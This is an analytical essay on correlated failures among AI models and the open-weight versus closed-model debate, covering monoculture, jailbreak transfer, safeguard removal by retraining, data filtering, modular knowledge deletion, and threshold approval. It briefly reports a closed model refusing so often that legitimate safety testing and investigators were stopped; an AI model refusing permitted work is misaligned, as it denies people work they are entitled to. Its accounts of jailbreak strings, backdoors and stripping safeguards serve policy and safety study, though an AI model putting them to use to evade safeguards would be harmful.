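Rausand and Lundteigen list features that make units likely to fail together, including shared design, software, procedures, maintenance staff and location. A checklist in an international safety standard puts β, the fraction of failures that hit all units at once, between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. β can be much higher for software, because a flaw in one copy of a program is in every identical copy. For an AI model, β depends on the kind of failure. Disk failures and hosting company bankruptcies are nearly independent, so β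 is low and extra copies help a lot. A backdoor in the original weights is in every copy, so β is close to 1 and extra copies hardly help.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, which is often too pessimistic. The binomial failure rate model instead assumes that each unit has some chance of failing when a shock arrives. If that chance is 90%, ten units will all fail in 35% of shocks, compared with 0.1% if it is 50%. Holders of the same AI model can therefore reduce their risk of failing together through fairly small differences, such as filtering requests differently or updating on different days.

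### One operating system and one security program

In September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm had spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, Daniel Geer and six other security specialists released a report called *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They warned that an attacker who found one flaw in Microsoft's operating system could use it nearly everywhere, because most of the world's computers ran that system. They compared this to a monoculture, a farming region that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. The report was published by a trade association that included Microsoft's competitors, but its argument applies to any dominant system, whoever makes it.

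Variety has drawbacks that the farming comparison doesn't show. An organisation that keeps the same confidential files on two operating systems gives thieves two ways to reach them, which makes a leak more likely. Its staff also have to learn to protect both systems.

The best-known recent monoculture failure happened on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon program and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to look for signs of attack, so an error in it can stop the whole machine. The update made Falcon check a list of 21 values, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Falcon looked for the missing value in memory outside the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had not caught the mismatch because earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position.

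CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows computers had crashed. Geer and his colleagues had worried about the operating system, but the damage was so great because large airlines, banks and hospitals had chosen the same security program. Many of them had set Falcon to stay one version behind, but that setting covered only the program itself, not this kind of update. CrowdStrike now sends such updates out in stages and lets customers delay them.

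Falcon is a closed product, so its failure is not evidence against open technology. Downloaded weights are less exposed to this kind of accident because they stay the same until users replace them. A bad new version would break everyone's system at once only if everyone's software downloaded it automatically. But if the first version has a flaw, every user has it from the beginning.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

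Bostrom warned that laboratories building on the same open code might give their AIs the same flaw. But openness should also let more developers compete, and AIs from several developers may differ more than AIs from one. He called the net effect on variety "ambiguous".

Experiments since then have measured how often models make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had ten AI agents answer 50 forecasting questions by trading with one another. When all ten used the same model, they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for a single agent working alone. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent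 forecasters, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.5.

Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. One suggested cause is that all three learned from much of the same public text. Their developers also used similar designs and training from human feedback.

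These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. If something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much independent models would agree, and that the answer depends on which models and questions one compares.

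There is evidence that models share security flaws as well as forecasting errors. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. They then tried the same strings on closed models. These worked in almost 90% of tests on GPT-3.5 and about half of those on GPT-4, but in only about 2% on Claude 2. The open models came from a family trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. A company that used Claude 2 as the backup for an OpenAI model would have been much better protected against this attack than one that switched between two OpenAI models.

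Sharing an algorithm can also cause harm when nothing breaks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied two firms that hire from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own reviewers or an algorithm available to both. A randomly chosen firm hires its top candidate, then the other hires its favourite of those left. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can be worse off using the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's reviewers.

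Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Suppose the reviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In a standard model of ranking errors, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own reviewers** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

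A firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both have switched, each gets 1.236 instead of the 1.241 it had before. If the algorithm underrates an excellent candidate, both firms may turn her down, whereas separate reviewers would give her a second chance. The loss in this example is tiny, and the gain from a much more accurate algorithm would outweigh it. Openly releasing a good model can encourage firms to converge on it by making it free to all of them, although a popular closed service can also lead firms to use the same model.

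### A few base models and one main hosting site

Most people who publish an open-weight model start from somebody else's. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models in *The ATOM Report* to see which ones people adapt. In January 2024, 1% of new adaptations were based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By February 2026, Qwen's share was 69%, and the share based on Meta's Llama had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

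Estimates of the total vary. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The difference may come partly from what people count. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the number at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with Qwen in its labels.

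These figures somewhat overstate how alike the open models are. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models of different sizes and generations, and a flaw in one may be absent from another. The models people adapt most often also aren't necessarily the ones they use most. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reported that DeepSeek handled 31% of its open-model traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27%.

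Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Downloads became much less concentrated after 2022, when hobbyists began adapting image generators, but concentration rose again in 2025. A sample of 2,875 popular models, about 0.3% of the total, accounted for half of all downloads.

Longpre and colleagues also found that many users get models from an intermediary. Three groups that convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A faulty or compromised conversion tool at one of these groups could damage models from many unrelated developers. A user who kept that group's copies of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek as backups for one another might then find the same problem in all three.

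Nearly everyone in this field also depends on Hugging Face, which had 13 million users and more than two million public models by the end of 2025. Even Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes its training data as well as its weights, relies on the site for distribution. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the usual limits on its traffic. This makes Ai2's work easier to obtain, but leaves Ai2 with more data to move if the arrangement ends.

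If Hugging Face went offline, models that people had already saved would keep working, but programs that download their weights from the site every time they start would not. Lambert and Brand point out that other channels exist, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and that cloud companies may keep their own copies. As the July break-in at Hugging Face showed, tampering would be harder to deal with than an outage, because a second site that automatically copied an altered file would spread the damage. A second site is safer if it also keeps older versions and gets its hashes directly from the developer.

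### Where openness has produced variety

Copies of an open technology can diverge as people modify them. After the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, OpenBSD's developers took OpenSSL's code, removed large parts of it and started a separate program called LibreSSL. Google made its own version, BoringSSL. In November 2022, OpenSSL's maintainers fixed two serious flaws that existed only in version 3 of their program. LibreSSL and BoringSSL didn't have them because they had split off years earlier. All three programs could still share an undiscovered flaw from before 2014.

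AI models change too, but many of the changes are superficial. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Judging by their labels and descriptions, related models resembled one another but changed quickly from one generation to the next. The study did not compare how the models behaved. One of its examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants. Of the 18 made directly from it, 13 were compressed versions and five had received further training. A compressed copy is meant to behave like the original, so it will probably keep most of the original's flaws.

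Ethereum has gone much further. It is a network of computers that jointly keeps a public record of payments and other transactions. Its developers publish a specification of how the network should work, and several teams have written their own programs, called clients, to follow it. People called validators deposit money for the right to run these clients and vote on each addition to the record. An addition becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. The effect of a faulty client therefore depends on how many of the validators, weighted by their deposits, use it:

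| Share using the faulty client | If the client crashes | If the client accepts an invalid transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Under a third | The others keep making additions final | The others reject the transaction |
| Between a third and two-thirds | Nothing new becomes final | The record splits and neither version becomes final |
| Over two-thirds | Nothing new becomes final | The invalid transaction becomes final |

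On 4 December 2025, just after a network upgrade, out-of-date votes from other computers made a client called Prysm recalculate old records repeatedly until it was overloaded. About a fifth of validators used Prysm. Participation in the voting fell to about 75%, and over four and a half hours the network missed 248 of its 1,344 opportunities to add to the record. But participation stayed above the two-thirds threshold, so transactions continued to become final.

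The network might not have coped with the same bug in Lighthouse, which ran on roughly half of the validators at the time. Each validator also needs a second kind of client to process transactions. In January 2024 about 84% of validators used Geth for this, enough that a serious bug in Geth could have made an invalid transaction final. That month, a flaw in a smaller rival, Nethermind, stopped about 8% of validators. It did little harm, but it drew attention to what a similar flaw in Geth could do, and large operators including Coinbase moved some of their validators to other clients. By late 2025 Geth's share had fallen to about half. These shares are estimates, because validators don't have to report which clients they use.

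Separately written programs can still fail together. In May 2023 a flood of old votes overloaded two Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku, and transactions stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes one day and over an hour the next. Another client, Lighthouse, coped better, and users could still make transactions. An experiment published in 1986 had found the same weakness. John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program independently, then tested every version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than if the failures had been independent. The programmers had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

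### What turns copies into alternatives

Ethereum's teams could write separate clients because the specification describes exactly what a client must do, but nobody can write such a specification for a language model. Getting a separate model means training one from scratch, which requires data, code and scarce computing power that open weights alone don't supply. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Even someone who has the data needs to change it, or the new model may inherit the same backdoor.

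Someone also has to pay for the duplicated work. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, has helped fund several client teams. Governments have begun to do something similar for AI. In 2025, according to Hugging Face, South Korea chose five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive domestic models. By February 2026, three South Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list together. If these organisations had only adapted Qwen, their models would have handled Korean better than the original but kept most of its hidden flaws.

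The licence has to let people modify the technology and offer the result to others, including commercially. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under more restrictive terms than its predecessor, K2. Alibaba released a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the largest version. A company that plans to build an alternative therefore has to check the terms of each new version.

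This helps only if users spread out across the alternatives. Lighthouse is a good client, which is partly why too many validators use it. Each validator has a reason to choose the most reliable program, even though the network would be safer if some chose another. Users also need to be able to switch easily in an emergency. Ethereum's clients follow common rules, so a validator can replace one with another fairly quickly. A business that has adjusted its instructions to one AI model may find that another gives worse results, so it may want to give the second model some everyday work before an emergency.

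Alternatives also need to be different enough that one law can't ban them all. RedMonk notes that, with rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. Under such a ban, an American company that kept Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen as backups for one another could lose the right to use all three on the same day. Replacing one of them with an American or European model, even a somewhat weaker one, would be safer.

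## Is one guarded system riskier than many copies nobody can recall?

In July 2026, reports that some American officials were considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models made an old disagreement about open weights public. Supporters of release think depending on a few closed systems is dangerous, however well their owners guard them, while critics think handing out copies that nobody can recall is more dangerous. Both sides put their case in writing within a few days.

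### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed the first version of the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. They argue that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them increases the danger by creating single points of failure. They admit, in the text Microsoft published, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that many people examining a model will find more of its flaws. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing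 power.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that his company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition, he wrote, but it would not stop criminals. It also would not address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States has. Such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret.

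Amodei would rather keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He would also require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants models tested before release to find out.

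The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. The signatories admit that release is hard to reverse, and Amodei opposes a ban. They still disagree about what to do with a capable open model when nobody knows how dangerous it is.

Amodei's tests would apply to everyone, but they would restrict developers of open weights more. If a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can add classifiers and sell it anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer of open weights has no dependable equivalent and might have to keep the weights private. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, calls Amodei's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless open models may soon exclude the best ones.

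The American government has so far done roughly the opposite of what Amodei wants. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly does not cover open ones.

### What each side sells

Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run AI, so it gains whenever another organisation runs a model itself. Huxiu's *美国AI开放权重呼声升高，中国模型竞争力促成双轨战略* (2026), a Chinese commentary, makes this point about Nvidia's support for openness. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and several smaller signatories charge customers for running open models. If criminals misused those models, most of the harm would fall on people outside these companies.

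Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open ones undercut its prices. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Amodei's opposition to a ban counts in his favour, because a ban would have helped his company. But a testing rule that kept rivals from publishing their best weights would also help Anthropic.

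OpenAI has been on both sides of this debate. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI as report says OpenAI, Anthropic lobby* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for tighter controls. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined later, while Anthropic did not.

All these companies would probably hold opinions that suit their business whether or not they were true, so their interests are a reason to check their arguments but don't show which side is right. People with less to sell also disagree with each other. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI told reporters that the industry "shouldn't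 open-source dangerous capabilities".

### Why restriction may be brittle

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a fuller argument against relying on a few guarded systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They object to nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include licences, export controls and bans on open weights.

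Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies meant to keep capable models away from bad actors are hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to train such models and the cost keeps falling. Governments would have to adopt ever harsher rules to get the same result. They also argue that the policies are brittle, because a society that relies on them may have nothing else ready when the weights leak, the model's safety training fails or an adversary trains its own model. And if only a few models remain, a flaw in one exposes every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means protecting the places where harm would occur, such as hospitals and power grids.

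In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet limiting the spread of bombs has still taken decades of inspections, diplomacy and even military confrontation. They see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI, and expect restrictions to delay its spread by a few months at most. They warn that society will suffer more "when the dam eventually breaks" if it has not invested in other defences.

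This understates the importance of chips. Few organisations can afford enough of them to train a frontier model. Narayanan and Kapoor call export controls on chips a modest measure and doubt they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

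Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised suppliers. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that buyers will evade chip controls, but it is weaker evidence about open weights, because someone who runs a downloaded model in private is already unsupervised.

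Even if restriction is brittle, that alone does not justify release, because a government can pay for better security at hospitals while developers keep their weights private. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list the release of an open-weight model and the theft of a closed one among the shocks that a resilient society has to absorb. Their argument does more to show that restriction should not be the only defence than to show that developers should release their weights.

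They also admit that their advice could backfire. Some of their policies, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections, should help however AI develops. They put open releases in a separate group of policies that would help if AI remains a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is harder with released weights than with most policies, because a government that regretted earlier releases could only prevent new ones.

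### What a developer gives up

When developers publish a model's weights, they lose the ability to monitor how people use it, fix it for everyone or withdraw it. AISI describes these losses as permanent.

Monitoring can discourage attackers even if it misses most of what they do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that hackers hesitated to use the best closed models because a provider might later expose their techniques and targets. If each request independently has a 5% chance of alerting the provider, an attacker who needs 50 requests will stay unnoticed only about 8% of the time. With a downloaded model, no provider sees the requests. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 was the first open model good enough at long tasks that attackers no longer had to choose between a capable model and staying hidden.

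SaferAI's tests give some idea of how much the safeguards differ. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Similar refusals stopped Hugging Face's investigators in July, so the result partly measures how much legitimate work Claude refuses.

The safeguards on closed models fail too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until the provider fixes a jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it, and in that sense one guarded system is a single point of failure. But the provider can fix it for everyone and close the accounts of people who exploited it.

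Some of the harm from open weights has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children, and that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The image generators were far from the most capable AI of their time, so they would have passed a test that looked only for catastrophic abilities.

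### Safeguards meant to survive a download

Anyone with a model's weights can switch off any filter published with it and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only try to make this so slow and expensive that most attackers give up.

The more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material even after 10,000 steps of further training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied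 in a request, so filtering offers less protection against an attacker who already has the right papers.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better on whole fields of science than on general behaviour, such as rudeness or refusing harmful requests. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attacking a program and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

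To test how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before releasing its weights in August 2025, and compared the results with other models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on questions about practical laboratory work. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

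OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology, and went ahead. The test was sensible because it measured what attackers could turn the model into as well as how it behaved as released. But comparing each release with the models already available can hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten releases in a row each raised the chance of grave misuse by 0.2 percentage points, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by two points.

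Tests can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That option suits closed models, so the publisher of an open model has to decide whether an inconclusive result is good enough to justify release.

Amodei points to newer research as a possible solution. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method developed at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to a model for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way, but training on virology papers mainly changes the virology module. The developer can later remove most of the model's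 knowledge of virology by deleting that module. In principle, a company could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model for vetted users.

Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and hardly affected the model's general performance. GRAM also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by retraining about as well as filtering. A competing method, which tries to remove knowledge after training, lost nearly all its effect under the same retraining.

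They then trained seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that deletion set larger models back further relative to complete models of the same size. In absolute terms, though, larger models still performed better on the deleted subject than smaller ones. Kimi K3 is 560 times the size of the largest model they trained. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is an indirect guide to whether someone could use them for harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

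Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Safer models would help businesses that want to avoid accidents, but they would do less to stop criminals, who can choose the least protected model available.

### How far behind are open models?

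If open models always trail closed ones, defenders get some warning of what attackers will soon be able to download. Recent estimates of the delay range from three to seven months:

| Source | Published | Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

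On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer exercises, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind. The American government's tests agree fairly closely with AISI's. CAISI (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, level in hacking ability with Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

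The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. It doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. Relying on a single test can also be misleading. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks.

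Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on its index of general ability in the first months of 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these scores understate the gap, because closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the leading companies' unreleased models are far ahead of open ones, and that the gap is probably widening. danielms, who works for a company that hosts open models, uses this argument to direct attention towards the closed laboratories. If the argument is right, the public will have more time to prepare for what criminals can download, but the people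 who control the unreleased models will have a larger advantage over everyone else.

The delay is useful only if defenders use it to prepare. AISI calls it "preparation time" for people who can already use the best closed models. Alexander expects six months to be enough for closed models to help with warnings and planning. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the delay this way, but maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

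A security fix can even help attackers until users install it. Firefox's developers publish each fix in the browser's source code before most users receive it in an update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to produce working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The developers could give attackers less time by shipping fixes sooner, which would also help against attackers using closed models.

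Z.ai itself created a little extra time by giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), delaying the weights for safety testing. Even so, the model was free to download by late September, when Anthropic published a report calling it a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox result supports at least part of its concern.

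### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show what someone would have to believe to favour release. Suppose that if a model stays closed, there is a 2% chance that a small group will capture it and use it to take control of a country, which would do 1,000 units of harm. Releasing the model cuts that chance to 1.5%, but raises the chance of grave misuse, such as a devastating attack by criminals, from 1% to 3%.

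| | If misuse costs 200 | If misuse costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if closed | 20 + 2 = 22 | 20 + 3 = 23 |
| Expected loss if released | 15 + 6 = 21 | 15 + 9 = 24 |
| Better choice | Release | Keep closed |

Release reduces the expected harm from capture by 0.5% of 1,000, or 5 units, and adds 2% of the harm misuse would cause. The two are equal when misuse would cause 250 units of harm. Two people could therefore agree on every probability, but one who thinks misuse would be a fifth as bad as capture should favour release, while one who thinks it would be nearly a third as bad should oppose it.

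Nobody knows any of these inputs. Release might even make capture more likely, since Bostrom showed how openness could help an unknown small group that lacked only one idea. In that case, release would fail this test however little harm misuse did. The effect on misuse depends on which models people can already download. If a similar one is available, another release changes both probabilities less, and the answer depends on which of them changes less. How bad misuse would be compared with capture is partly a moral judgement.

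Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, if the estimates for the fall in the chance of capture, the cost of capture and the rise in the chance of misuse could each be ten times too high or too low, the break-even cost could be anywhere between 0.25 and 250,000. That range is too wide to guide a decision, but the calculation is still useful for spotting arguments that count only one of the two dangers.

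It can also put a value on waiting. Suppose the harm from misuse is equally likely to be 200 or 300, and six months of testing would reveal which. Releasing now gains one unit in the first case and loses one in the second, for an average of zero. Waiting, and then releasing only if the harm is 200, gains half a unit on average. A developer should wait if the delay loses less than that, including what users lose in the meantime. If developers could recall weights, they would have no such reason to wait, because they could release the model at once and withdraw it if testing showed the harm was 300.

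### Hacking and biology

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on the threat, so the same release could be worthwhile for its effect on cybersecurity but reckless because of its biological risks.

Defenders against hackers can run the same model as the attackers, find the same flaws and fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have long outperformed people at finding flaws. Anyone can download fuzzers, and they became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better than intruders do. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind were painful. When computer worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down major websites, and schools and hospitals may be similarly exposed to AI.

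Papadatos thinks attackers will adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang says experts in an early survey also tended to think attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This evidence doesn't settle who will gain more in the long run, but defenders can improve their position by working faster.

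Amodei doubts this is true of biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting the public would take years even in the best case. The first Covid-19 vaccines received approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. A warning of four to seven months is useful to someone repairing a browser but is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

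Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs more than information. An attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills, and governments can intervene at these steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Intervening at these steps is probably the best available defence, because it also works against attackers who don't use AI. But OpenAI's tests weaken the point about practical skills. The tests covered laboratory troubleshooting that people usually learn by experience, and the best models came close to the experts, although answering questions about this work is still much easier than doing it.

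Alexander is less worried because he expects a small disaster to come before a large one. Most bioterrorists have been bad at carrying out attacks, and he notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He thinks AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will ban open weights after the first few deaths. He grants that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack between those two stages.

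His plan also works only if the models released before the first attack are too weak to enable a much worse one, since a ban wouldn't remove them from people's computers. Filtering could make that more likely. It seems to work best on whole fields of science, such as virology, where wide access helps defenders least. It is less promising for hacking, because a model that knew too little to attack a program would also be little help in repairing it.

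## Can control be spread without publishing everything?

A developer can share control of a model with a limited number of outsiders without publishing the weights. It can require several people to approve important decisions, give chosen users revocable access to the model, deposit copies with other organisations, or let independent experts monitor the developer's work. It can reverse most of these arrangements if they go wrong, which it could not do with a public release.

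### Requiring several people to agree

Suppose five people hold keys, and nobody can copy a model's weights or publish a new version unless at least three of them consent. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others, the chance of compromising at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The first term covers the ten ways of compromising exactly three holders, the second covers four, and the third covers five. If one person could approve the action alone, the attacker's chance would be 0.05, about 43 times as high.

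Threshold approval can also block something that ought to happen, because holders fall ill or lose their keys. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable, three must be missing before the rest fall short, so the chance of deadlock is also about 0.0012. Raising the threshold makes misuse less likely and deadlock more likely:

| Consents needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
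| 1 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 33,000 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |

A developer can require a different number of consents for each action. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it might need four. Switching off a model that has begun to cause harm is urgent and easy to reverse, so one or two might be enough.

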